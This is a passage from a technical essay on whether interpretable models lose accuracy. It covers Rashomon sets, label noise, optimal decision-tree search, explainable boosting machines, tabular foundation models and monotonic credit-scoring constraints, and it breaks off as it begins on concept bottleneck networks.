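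Approximation theory's guarantees for simple models can weaken as the number of inputs grows. Semenova, Rudin and Parr list a result for one family of smooth functions of $d$ variables, which a function with $N$ constant pieces can approximate to within a distance proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. Halving this guaranteed distance takes twice as many pieces with one variable and 1,024 times as many with ten. The guarantee covers the worst function in the family, so real data may be easier to approximate, but it gives little reason to expect small trees to be accurate on tables with dozens of columns.

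They also prove a version without the closeness premise, in which the simpler class is a random draw from the complex one. The size of the draw needed then depends heavily on the size of the Rashomon set. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a random draw of 526 will contain at least one good model with a probability above 99%. If only 0.1% are good, the draw must be about 5,000. They call this set-up artificial, since nobody chooses readable models at random. Readable models can share a weakness, as depth-limited trees do when they all fail on parity.

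Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that most of the argument's conditions are hard to check on real data. They suggest checking instead whether several very different methods perform about equally well without overfitting. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. On all 52 data sets they tried, as they made the model class more complex, training error fell at first while the Rashomon ratio stayed level or rose. After that, training error barely changed and the ratio fell. The turning point was often a good place to stop adding complexity.

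### The path from noise to simpler models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why so many real data sets have large Rashomon ratios. They argue that label noise increases the variance of the loss, so the model generalises less well to new cases, and that in response the analyst chooses a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are good.

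For the first step, suppose each label flips with probability $\rho$, which is less than one half. A model now counts as wrong if it was wrong and the label stayed the same, or if it was right and the label flipped. Its error therefore becomes

$$R_\rho(f)=(1-\rho)R(f)+\rho\,(1-R(f))=(1-2\rho)R(f)+\rho$$

The loss on each case is 0 or 1, so a model with error $R_\rho(f)$ has a loss variance of $R_\rho(f)(1-R_\rho(f))$, which grows as the error approaches one half. A model with 5% error has a variance of 0.048. If 10% of labels flip at random, its error rises to 14% and its variance to 0.120. Semenova and colleagues prove that such noise raises the variance of any fixed model with an error below one half. They extend the result to noise that differs between inputs and to groups of data that move closer together. They cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real data sets are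 noisy.

The second step concerns the gap between training error and true error. Let $M$ be the number of models in the true Rashomon set and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance of the loss among them. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every model in that set satisfies

$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\le\frac{2}{3n}\ln\frac{M}{\eta}+\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{M}{\eta}}$$

With 1,000 examples, 1,000 good models and $\eta=0.05$, the rise in variance from 0.048 to 0.120 increases the upper bound on the gap from 3.7 to 5.5 percentage points. A higher upper bound does not prove that the gap itself is larger, so the second step also depends on experiments.

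The third step is an assumption about how analysts behave, and no theorem covers it. Semenova and colleagues simulated an analyst who uses cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. They added label noise to four data sets and trained decision trees with CART. With more noise, the gap between training and validation accuracy widened for trees of a fixed depth, and cross-validation selected shallower trees. For boosted models, it selected fewer trees.

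In this step, the analyst accepts some approximation error to reduce estimation error, so the choice depends on the amount of data. The main term of the bound depends on $\sigma^2/n$, and the variance $\sigma^2$ of a 0-or-1 loss cannot exceed 0.25. For the model with 5% error, about five times as many examples would therefore offset any amount of noise in that term. An analyst with plenty of data may have no reason to simplify.

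For the fourth step, Semenova and colleagues prove that the Rashomon ratio falls as decision trees get deeper, provided that the inputs are yes-or-no and every branch grows to the full depth. They assume that every leaf of every good tree classifies clearly more training examples correctly than incorrectly, and that some inputs are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves. The proof also requires fewer than 16 inputs at depth two and fewer than 256 at depth three. On 19 real data sets, the ratio fell as trees became deeper or linear models used more inputs. They prove more directly that in ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, random noise in the inputs acts like a stronger penalty and increases the ratio.

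A higher Rashomon ratio in a simpler class does not mean that the class is accurate, because the Rashomon set is defined relative to the best model in that class. On ten-bit parity, all trees of depth nine or less are right only half the time, yet their Rashomon ratio is 1 because they are equally accurate. Their leaves are also right only half the time, which violates the assumption in the proof. The analyst should therefore accept the simpler class only after checking, in the third step, that it predicts new cases at least as well as the more complex one.

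Semenova and colleagues also describe a shorter path, in which noise enlarges the Rashomon set without any change in the model class. On 12 data sets, they flipped up to 25% of the labels, made 25 noisy copies at each noise level, and counted every good decision tree of depth four. The number of good trees increased with noise on average, and in most data sets the good trees also disagreed with each other more often. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to the size of the Rashomon set is mostly experimental.

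### Seven models of credit risk

The FICO data set records 23 variables about each loan applicant's credit history and whether the applicant defaulted. FICO, a large American credit-scoring company, released it for a competition to explain opaque models. According to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, the organisers thought no model of these data could be both interpretable and accurate. Rudin's team compared seven types of model over ten test folds, separate parts of the data that take turns as the test set.

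| Model | Test accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.697 | 0.017 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0.720 | 0.029 |
| Neural network, eight layers | 0.722 | 0.022 |
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 0.024 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 0.727 | 0.023 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.023 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 0.738 | 0.020 |

The two most accurate models are also among the most readable. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The two-layer additive model computes a score for each category of variables, such as late payments, and combines the scores. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues also trained a seven-leaf decision tree, which took 8.1 seconds to find and is about 72% accurate on both training and test data. A generalised additive model with 11 variables and no interactions reached 72.3%.

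These results are good evidence that interpretability reduces performance little or not at all on this task, at least compared with the opaque models in the table. They are weaker evidence that extreme simplicity doesn't reduce it. The seven-leaf tree scores nearly two points below the best model. That gap is less than one standard deviation between folds, but an average over ten folds is more precise than the score from a single fold. If the folds were independent, the average's standard error would be about 0.6 points, so the difference could be real.

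The models also reach similar accuracy by relying on different variables, as the Rashomon effect would suggest. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much the loss rose. Scrambling the share of available credit a borrower was using raised logistic regression's loss by 23% but did not affect the two-layer additive model's. For boosted trees, the most important of the three reported variables was an outside estimate of the borrower's risk.

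Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, report that a tree with five leaves matches the accuracy of opaque models on the FICO data. On seven other data sets about credit or re-arrest, trees needed four to ten leaves. These numbers depend on how close in accuracy a tree must be to count as a match, but trees of this size are easy to read.

The accuracy of every model levels off near 73%. This could be due to noise, meaning that the remaining defaults can't be predicted from these 23 variables, or all seven methods could be missing the same pattern. Noise is more likely because the methods are so different, but the results in the table don't rule out a missed pattern.

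Bruce Hoadley, who had worked on credit scoring at the same company when it was called Fair, Isaac, described a similar result in a comment printed with Breiman's 2001 paper. He had 36 borrower characteristics available, and his additive models performed equally well on the test sample with anywhere from 27 to 36 of them. He kept the model with 27, which had 162 weights. He then tried adding interactions between characteristics, but none improved the score. The model slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights, though Hoadley said he could not claim this would work for every data set.

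His model was simpler than the neural network but larger than the company's usual scorecards, which used about 15 characteristics. It also beat a more traditional scorecard with fewer characteristics, both on the original test sample and on samples taken one, two and three years later. So the extra characteristics helped even on noisy credit data, and they continued to help as conditions changed.

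Hoadley concluded that simplicity and accuracy need not conflict. Breiman replied that the Fair, Isaac algorithm was "an exception". Rudin thinks Breiman was mistaken and that Hoadley's result is the norm. Hoadley's data and the later FICO data support her view for credit scoring, but they come from the same company and the same kind of problem, so they cannot show how common such results are elsewhere.

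### Whether noise removes a difference or makes it harder to detect

A noisy task can still need a complex tree, as parity shows. Suppose 10% of the labels in the ten-bit task flip at random. The exact rule's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%, which is the best any model can do. Trees of depth nine or less are still right half the time, and the additive score's accuracy falls from 62% to about 60%. The gap between the exact rule and the shallow trees shrinks from 50 points to 40.

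More data would reveal the difference. With five examples of each of the 1,024 inputs, a tree that checks every bit could label each leaf by majority vote. Fewer than 1% of the leaves would get the wrong label, and the tree would predict fresh noisy labels with about 89% accuracy. Even more data would bring it closer to 90%, while the shallow trees would stay at 50%.

The formula for noisy error shows that random label flips multiply the difference between any two models' error rates by $1-2\rho$, so the difference shrinks but the better model remains better. A fixed margin $\theta$ then includes models that were worse by up to $\theta/(1-2\rho)$ on clean labels, which helps explain why the Rashomon set grows. Smaller differences also take more test cases to detect, and the number needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2\rho)^2$.

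| Labels flipped | A 5-point gap becomes | A 1-point margin admits models worse by | Test cases needed, compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 points | 1 point | 1 times |
| 10% | 4 points | 1.25 points | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 2.5 points | 2 points | 4 times |
| 40% | 1 point | 5 points | 25 times |

Boner and colleagues prove a closely related result for algorithms that minimise error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf. With unlimited data, training with a fraction $\rho$ of noisy labels selects the same tree as training on clean labels with a penalty of $\lambda/(1-2\rho)$. If $\lambda$ is one percentage point, a leaf must improve accuracy by one point to be worth adding with clean labels, but must improve clean accuracy by two points when 25% of labels are noisy.

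They also prove that the best penalised model on noisy data is either as complex and accurate as the best one without noise, or simpler and strictly less accurate on clean labels. So when noise leads to a simpler model, some accuracy is lost in exchange for a smaller penalty. Without a penalty, random label flips don't change the best model. An analyst who lowers the penalty as more data arrive would therefore return to the complex model wherever it is more accurate.

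The source of the noise determines whether the smaller gap reflects the real difference between the models. If the outcome itself is partly random, such as whether someone will commit a crime within two years, a complex model has less to offer. If the noise comes from clerical errors, the test set understates the difference. When 25% of labels are recorded wrongly, a gap of 2.5 points on the test set corresponds to 5 points on the true labels. Semenova and colleagues suspect that real data contain both kinds of noise.

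Noise may also be unevenly distributed, in which case its average level does not show how much a complex model can gain. If a label flips with probability $\rho_x$ for input $x$, each mistake on the clean labels adds only $1-2\rho_x$ to the error measured on noisy labels. Suppose a complex model corrects a simple one on 5% of cases. This lowers the measured error by one percentage point if the labels in those cases flip 40% of the time, but by the full five points if those labels never flip, however noisy the rest of the data is.

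Small samples, like noise, can produce a large Rashomon set. *VAR* (2025), which presents a visual tool for comparing models in a Rashomon set, cites work showing that finite data inevitably leave several good models that nobody can tell apart. Some of these models will turn out to be worse as more data arrive. A team that must choose now may still reasonably prefer the readable one, since it has no evidence that another is better. But with more data, the readable model might prove less accurate.

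### Noisy and noise-free tasks

Rudin distinguishes noisy tasks, in which identical inputs can have different labels, from noise-free tasks, in which the input determines the label. Predicting re-arrest is noisy, while recognising a chair in a photograph is noise-free in her sense, because the photograph determines whether there is a chair in it. She says that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, which she considers noise-free, but have had no impact on many noisy problems "because they can't".

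Given this concession, her argument gives no reason to expect that an interpretable model can be equally accurate on images or text. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues add that Rashomon sets can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the labels without noise. They say high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models by default, but they would allow exceptions, including when an opaque model is 100% accurate or when nobody has a practical way to build an interpretable one.

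The division is a useful rough guide, but noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for a simple model to do well. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues give the MNIST digits as a data set with little noise on which almost any method performs well, because its classes lie far apart. Noisy parity shows that noise is not sufficient. It also contradicts their claim that knowing the data are noisy is enough to determine, before seeing any data, whether simpler accurate models will exist. In her own, more careful statement of the theory, Rudin requires both enough noise and a simpler class of models that can represent the complex one well enough, and noisy parity fails the second condition.

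"Because they can't" is therefore too strong. Noise limits the accuracy of every model, but a complex model may still be the only one that reaches that limit. The claim is more plausible as a generalisation about the tables that credit agencies, courts and hospitals collect, where patterns as intricate as parity may be rare.

The same division helps to explain why simple approximations of opaque models often work poorly. An opaque model always gives the same output for the same input, so approximating it with a simple model is a noise-free task with a complicated rule. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in this task, even when a simple model trained on the original noisy labels would predict the outcome as well as the opaque one.

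## What readable models lose on tables of data

Rudin attributed much of the accuracy gap between Breiman's trees and his forests to CART's greedy search, which picks one split at a time and never revisits it. If she is right, that part of the gap is optimisation error, and a better search should close it without making the tree larger.

At each step, a greedy algorithm tries every available split and keeps the one that leaves the labels least mixed. A common measure of mixing is entropy. Suppose a split sends $n_1$ of $n$ training examples one way and $n_0$ the other, and the shares of positive labels in the two groups are $p_1$ and $p_0$. The algorithm picks the split with the lowest value of

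$$\frac{n_1}{n}H(p_1)+\frac{n_0}{n}H(p_0),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 when half of a group is positive and 0 when every label in it is the same. (CART often uses a similar measure called Gini impurity, which leads to the same problem.)

Splitting on either input of exclusive-or leaves each group half positive, so the entropy stays at 1. If a third input matches the label in 60% of cases and is otherwise unrelated to the first two, splitting on it lowers the entropy to 0.97, so the greedy algorithm chooses it. Inside each branch, splitting on either original input does not lower the entropy further, so a greedy tree two levels deep is 60% accurate. The best tree of the same depth ignores the third input and is always right. More data would not help the greedy algorithm, because the third input is the best single split.

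Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, prove that this can happen at any depth limit. There are always data on which a greedy tree barely beats guessing while the tree found by their own search is almost always right. The difference is smaller on most real tables. They cite measurements in which optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to ten points on some data sets. An average gain would have closed Breiman's 1.1-point gap on the diabetes data, but not the nine-point gap on the letters data.

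### Searching for the best tree

GOSDT, short for Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, looks for the tree with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of training examples misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of leaves}$$

within a depth limit, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each leaf.

Trying every tree would take far too long, so the algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the lowest possible loss for each group of examples that a partial tree can produce. The upper bound is the loss from making the group a single leaf, which is $\lambda$ plus the fraction of all examples misclassified by predicting the group's most common label. No tree for the group can have a loss below the lower bound, which starts at no more than $2\lambda$ because any split creates at least two leaves. Suppose that there are 1,000 examples, that $\lambda$ is 0.01 and that a split on age leaves two groups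 with 30 and 20 minority labels. Stopping there would give a loss of $0.04+0.03=0.07$. If the lower bounds for the two sides of a split on income have already reached 0.06 and 0.02, then no tree that starts with income can have a loss below 0.08, and the algorithm can discard all such trees without building them.

Even with these bounds, a full search with $k$ yes-or-no inputs and depth $d$ faces on the order of $(2k)^d$ groups in the worst case, which is 320 billion for 100 inputs and depth five. Babbar and colleagues reduce this with an algorithm called SPLIT. They noticed that greedy choices do most harm near the top of a tree and little near the leaves, where few splits remain. For a tree of depth five, SPLIT searches all combinations of splits in the top two levels and assumes greedy splits below. It then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. A faster version, LicketySPLIT,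 looks one level ahead at every step, and its running time grows only with the square of the number of inputs.

On a data set of bicycle rentals in Washington, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT usually about one. Their penalised errors on test data were similar. For very small trees, all three took about a second. The same idea speeds up the search for whole Rashomon sets of trees. On ten resampled copies of the FICO credit data, it cut the time from 5,564 seconds to 337, and 528 of the 542 trees it returned belonged to the true Rashomon set.

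The "optimal" tree is the best one for the training sample, so it can still overfit. The search also needs yes-or-no inputs, so someone must first reduce a column such as income to a few thresholds. Babbar and colleagues choose the thresholds using a larger set of trees, and acknowledge that this step can exclude the best tree for the original numbers.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared GOSDT with ordinary greedy trees on 79 classification data sets and found no gain in accuracy from the better search. The greedy trees scored slightly higher, but GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes. One reason may be that the greedy trees could grow to depth six with no penalty for each leaf, so they could make up for poor splits by adding more. The use of the F1 score may also have counted against GOSDT. F1 combines the share of predicted positives that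 are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. GOSDT minimises the total number of errors, and when positives are rare it can do this by predicting very few of them, which lowers F1. Consistent with this, the study found that GOSDT's results were unusually sensitive to unbalanced classes.

These results are compatible with the gap of one to two points if that gap is for trees of similar size. A better search can make a tree more accurate at a given size or smaller at a given accuracy. For a reader who wants a short tree, the reduction in size is as useful as the gain in accuracy.

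### How an explainable boosting machine fits its curves

Even the best small tree puts all its examples into a handful of groups and gives everyone in a group the same prediction. A generalised additive model can respond to every variable for every case. The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which computes a score of the form

$$s(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)\in P}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

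Each $f_j$ is a curve for one variable, and $P$ is a short list of pairs of variables that get a joint term. For a yes-or-no outcome, the model converts the score into a probability.

Training begins with every curve flat. The algorithm fits a very small tree to the current model's errors, using only the first variable. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that variable's curve, then repeats the process with the next variable and the remaining errors. Suppose a model of house prices overestimates houses below 80 square metres by 40,000 euros on average and underestimates larger ones by 20,000. With a step size of 5%, the curve for floor area drops by 2,000 euros below 80 square metres and rises by 1,000 above it. After thousands of rounds, each curve is the sum of the small trees that used its variable. Anyone can plot the curve and read off what a given value contributes.

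The small steps keep the algorithm from attributing a pattern shared by several variables entirely to the first one. The algorithm can also fit several small trees on resampled data and average them to reduce the effect of chance in the sample. Rudin and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which averaging shallow trees on one variable at a time generally performed best among ways to fit such curves.

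After fitting the curves, the algorithm checks which pairs of variables best explain the remaining errors and gives the most useful pairs a joint term, shown as a heat map. Because it examines both variables in a pair together, it can find exclusive-or, which a greedy tree misses. The model still cannot represent the parity of three or more bits, because no sum of one- and two-variable terms can express it.

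*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, cites work in which two-variable terms substantially raised the accuracy of additive models while keeping them interpretable. Whether a model stays interpretable depends on how many terms it has. *BAM* (2026), which tests a new additive model, uses the main EBM software's default limit of five pairs per variable. A table with 20 variables could therefore produce 20 curves and 100 heat maps, and few people would study all of them, even though each is easy to read.

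The survey also notes that additive models are hard to interpret when there are more than two classes. Each class then has its own curve for every variable, and the probability of a class depends on how its score compares with the scores of the other classes. The curve for one disease may rise with age while the probability of that disease falls, because the scores for other diseases rise faster.

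### Comparisons with ordinary opaque models

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned every model and used cross-validation, for a total of 68,500 training runs, or about 245 for each model on each data set. Tuning every model made the comparison fairer, because a tuned model can easily beat one that runs on its default settings. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data.

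This conclusion rules out the claim that accuracy always falls as readability rises, but it is compatible with a small average loss, or with a large loss on a few data sets. Some "commonly used" models are also readable. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an earlier study by members of the same group had six comparison models, and two of them were logistic or linear regression and a single decision tree. The relevant comparisons for an additive model are the other four: random forests, two kinds of boosted trees and a neural network.

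A study that used simpler readable models found losses of accuracy more often. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes the study, which tested readable and opaque models on nearly 100 classification data sets. The readable models were short trees, small sets of rules and linear models with few parameters. On almost 70% of the data sets, a readable model could replace the opaque one without loss of accuracy. On the remaining 30 or so it could not, so a team can't assume that its own table will be free of a trade-off.

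Older evidence supports the same conclusion. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of data sets. The remaining 10% can matter. For example, predictive power could mean the improvement over always guessing the most common class. If guessing is wrong 50% of the time and the complex model is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model with 90% of the complex model's improvement is wrong 14% of the time, which is 40% more errors.

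*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, a systematic review of 143 papers with 430 data sets, found no consistent advantage for either additive models or neural networks on the most common measures. The review is useful because its papers come from many fields and few of them aim to promote a new kind of additive model. But boosted trees have long been harder to beat on tabular data than standard neural networks, so matching neural networks is weaker evidence that additive models lose little accuracy than matching boosted trees would be.

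### Large differences among readable models

The size of the gap also depends on which readable model a study picks. Billa and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on this, from 216 real data sets, 137 for regression (predicting a number) and 79 for classification into two classes. They excluded synthetic data because it often comes from exact formulas that would favour some methods. They count 16 methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, but several, such as the EBM, are in both lists. They tuned each model for up to 50 rounds on each part of the data, and the study took more than 700,000 training runs.

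In regression, Billa and colleagues found a clear order. The EBM ranked first, followed by a group of three: symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), an additive neural network called IGANN, and a polynomial model that drops weak terms. Single trees, plain linear models and a method that predicts from the nearest known cases did worst. When they compared scores instead of ranks, the difference between the EBM and symbolic regression was not statistically significant. The order stayed much the same on test data with a different range of outcomes from the training data, but trees and the polynomial model did relatively worse.

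In classification, the models had no stable ranking. The EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, was clearly behind, while the others overlapped. Splitting the data sets by size, balance or difficulty did not produce a stable ranking either. Differences are harder to detect with fewer classification data sets, but Billa and colleagues also found much less structure in the results.

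None of these 16 methods is an opaque model such as a boosted forest, so the study cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. It does show that, in regression, comparing an opaque model with a linear model or a single tree will often exaggerate that loss, because part of the gap comes from choosing a weak readable model.

Models' settings can also change how they rank. IGANN's inventors had reported that it could beat the EBM, especially on small data sets. Billa and colleagues found the opposite, and they attribute the difference to the earlier study having run the EBM without two-variable terms.

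Readable models can take longer to train. In a comparison by Billa and colleagues, GOSDT needed about 100 times as long as an ordinary tree, and IGANN was the slowest of the methods they timed. They call this extra time an "interpretability tax", which is a little misleading because they compared these models with simpler readable ones, not with opaque ones, and some opaque models are also slow. Each method also ran on a single processor core, which put IGANN at a particular disadvantage because neural networks train much faster on graphics chips. For most tables, the extra time is a matter of minutes, and SPLIT shows that a better algorithm can remove much of it.

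### The strongest opaque models on tables

For many years, boosted trees were the usual opaque benchmark for tables. They now have strong rivals in tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes how the field developed. The first such model, TabPFN, was trained on millions of synthetic data sets. An analyst gives it a whole training table together with new cases, and it predicts the labels of the new cases in a single pass, without further training or tuning. The original version handled up to 1,000 rows, and the version of early 2025 handled 10,000. TabPFN-2.5 handles 50,000 and matches complex combinations of models tuned for four hours.

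Newer versions have a larger lead. In 2026, the consultancy AIMultiple compared several of them with older methods using AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases. "Mixed" tables contain both numbers and categories.

| Tables | Leading foundation models | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 rows, numeric | 93.7% | Logistic regression, 91.2% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 rows, mixed | 85.5% | Boosted trees, 83.4% |
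| Over 10,000 rows, numeric | 99.6% | Boosted trees, 97.0% |
| Over 10,000 rows, mixed | 89.2% | Boosted trees, 87.6% |

These figures come from a commercial website and deserve less weight than a peer-reviewed benchmark. The third row seems to rest on a single data set about electricity prices. Still, the foundation models lead by about two points even on large tables, where boosted trees used to catch up. Kruschel and colleagues published their comparison in 2024, before most of these models existed, so an additive model that ties with boosted trees may now be a point or two behind the best opaque model.

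Logistic regression, the only readable model in the table, is a poor guide to the gap. Its AUC on small mixed tables was 77.5%, but it gives each variable a single weight, which is much more restrictive than the curve an EBM fits, and Billa and colleagues found the EBM slightly ahead of logistic regression in classification. A fair test would run a tuned EBM on the same tables as the newest foundation models. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark designed for continual updates, is a natural place to do this. Its sources include the FICO data, records of credit-card defaults and data on company bankruptcies, the kinds of table for which people most often want a readable model.

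### Making a foundation model easier to inspect

Miftachov and colleagues tried to make a foundation model easier to inspect instead of replacing it. Their method, KernelICL, keeps most of an existing network called TabICL but changes the last step. Each prediction becomes a weighted average of the labels in the training table:

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{K(x,x_i)}{\sum_j K(x,x_j)}$$

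where $K$ measures how similar the new case $x$ is to the training case $x_i$. Suppose a borrower resembles three past borrowers, at distances of 0, 1 and 2, and $K$ is $e^{-\text{distance}^2}$. The weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. If the first and third borrowers defaulted, the predicted probability of default is 0.73, and a loan officer can look up the cases behind it.

They define four levels of interpretability. An ordinary network is opaque. A "mechanistic" model must predict with a weighted average, as above. A "geometric" model must also place new and old cases in the same space, so that the weights reflect similarity within it. A "distance-based" model may use only the distance between two cases in that space. KernelICL has one geometric version, which compares the directions of two points, and two distance-based versions. One gives closer cases more weight, and the other averages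 a fixed number of nearest neighbours equally.

Miftachov and colleagues report that KernelICL performs on par with existing tabular foundation models on 55 data sets. Moving from the geometric to the distance-based level need not reduce accuracy. If all points lie at distance 1 from the origin, the squared distance between two points $q$ and $k$ is $2-2q^\top k$, so the distance and the inner product determine each other. With matching settings, the two versions then give identical weights and predictions.

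The number of past cases behind a prediction can still create a trade-off. Miftachov and colleagues measure this number with perplexity, which is 10 when ten cases share the weight equally. It is about 1.9 in the example of the three borrowers, because one case dominates. A person can check five cases but not 500, yet an average of only a few cases is noisy. If 70% of similar borrowers default, the share among five of them has a standard error of about 20 percentage points, compared with 5 points among 100. KernelICL lets the user choose how to balance accuracy against ease of inspection.

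KernelICL is only partly interpretable. A loan officer can see which past borrowers affect a prediction and by how much, but not how the large neural network determines which borrowers are similar. KernelICL's accuracy is therefore good evidence that the last step of such a network can be transparent with little loss of accuracy, but it provides little evidence about how much accuracy would be lost by making the whole model readable.

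### The price of monotonicity in credit scoring

Another partial form of interpretability is to require that a prediction always moves in a sensible direction. A bank may insist that a longer history of late payments never lowers a borrower's estimated risk. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured what such rules cost boosted trees that predict default. He trained each model with and without the rules on the same data, with the same options for tuning, and defined the price as

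$$\frac{\text{AUC without rules}-\text{AUC with rules}}{\text{AUC without rules}}\times100\%$$

A 2.4% loss would lower an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.88. He also measured the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The table shows his averages over three software libraries.

| Data set | Training examples | Inputs with a rule | Loss of AUC | Rise in Brier score |
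|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

On the two largest data sets, the rules lose almost no accuracy. The Lending Club result is especially useful because Koklev trained the models on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018, much as a lender would use them. With so many examples, little estimation error remains, so the loss of accuracy inherent in using these particular rules must also be small.

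The rules did constrain the models. When Koklev reversed their directions, the average loss of AUC for one of the libraries rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and its loss on the Give Me Some Credit dataset rose from 0.2% to 21.2%. Sensible rules lower AUC only slightly on these data because the true relationships mostly follow them already.

The Polish data are the exception. The Brier score rose by 12.9%, which is less than 0.006 in absolute terms. Fewer than 5% of the companies went bankrupt, so a model that gave every company the same average risk would score only about 0.045, and the starting score was below that. A measure that focuses on the rare bankruptcies fell by 14% to 16%, depending on the library, so the loss still matters to anyone who wants to find failing companies.

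Koklev suggests that how much a readable model loses may depend on the number of rules relative to the number of examples. His data do not support this well. German Credit and Polish Bankruptcy both have between five and six rules per 1,000 training examples, yet their average losses were 0.3% and 2.4%. But the German test set has only 300 cases, and for one library the plausible range for the loss runs from −1.0% to 3.2%, so the true loss on German Credit could be as high as on Polish Bankruptcy.

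Overlap between the inputs may also explain the Polish result. Many of the table's 64 financial ratios describe similar things, but a rule applies to one ratio while the others stay fixed. Higher profit relative to sales usually means lower risk, but it may not among companies with the same profit relative to assets. A rule that is right about a ratio on its own can therefore be wrong inside the model. Reversing the rules made the loss only 1.6 times as large on these data, which fits the idea that some of the original directions were unhelpful.

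Even with every monotonicity rule in place, a boosted model still combines hundreds of trees, so it isn't fully readable. The rules add only one reassuring property, and making the model fully readable may reduce accuracy more than they do.

### What predicts a gap

More data can shrink the accuracy lost to a constraint or make the loss more apparent, depending on whether the constraint is true. Koklev's rules about late payments and debt mostly agree with how default works, so with enough examples the models with and without the rules learn nearly the same thing. Billa and colleagues saw the opposite with symbolic regression, which did very well on small data sets but fell behind other readable models on larger ones, and longer training did not help. The formulas stayed short even when the data could support longer ones. Billa and colleagues suspect that the method's strong preference for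 short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. A readable model that is more accurate than its alternatives on 500 rows may therefore be less accurate than them on 50,000, as the small regression was in the earlier example with 50 inputs.

Interactions between variables matter most for additive models. *FlagGAM* (2026) builds simple rules from one variable at a time, such as "income below 30,000", and adds up their points. When a random forest combined the same rules, classification results improved and approached those of the strongest tree-based models. Both versions had the same information, so the gain came from letting the rules interact. *BAM* compared its model to EBMs with and without two-variable terms. The model matched additive models without these terms but came close to those with them on only some data sets. On a new table, a team can check for interactions by training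 an EBM with and without two-variable terms and comparing both with boosted trees. If the terms improve accuracy and boosted trees improve it further, interactions among three or more variables may explain the remaining gap.

Billa and colleagues found that the choice of regression method made little difference to performance when one variable was strongly correlated with the outcome. When the relationship was far from linear, linear models performed worse than additive models, trees and symbolic regression.

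Gaps also seem larger in regression than in classification. *FlagGAM*'s additive version was competitive with other additive and rule-based models in classification, but it was less accurate than the EBM and tree ensembles on two of three regression data sets (California house prices and wine quality). This may be because a classifier only needs to put each case on the right side of a threshold. If the true probability of default is 90%, a model that estimates 60% still predicts "default" correctly, whereas in regression every such error counts. This can't be the whole explanation, because Billa and colleagues found no stable order among classifiers even when they used the Brier score, which does penalise that estimate of 60%.

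In regression, the properties of a data set predicted how much better one method would do than another for most pairs of methods tested. In classification they almost never did, so a team with a yes-or-no outcome has to train several models on its own data to find out how much accuracy they would lose by using a readable one.

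## What transparency costs in neural networks

A small decision tree or a sum of curves can be readable because the columns of a table mean something to people. Single pixels and letters mean little, so researchers who want a readable model of images or text usually start from a neural network and change how it works. They can make it base its predictions on named concepts, remove most of its internal connections, or train it to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. None of these changes makes the whole network readable, so a small loss of accuracy is worthwhile only if people can follow a large part of the computation in return.

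### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. A neural network $g$ turns the input $x$ into scores for a list of named concepts, and a second function $f$ predicts the label from those scores alone:

$$x\ \xrightarrow{\ g\ }\ \hat c\ \xrightarrow{\ f\ }\ \hat y$$

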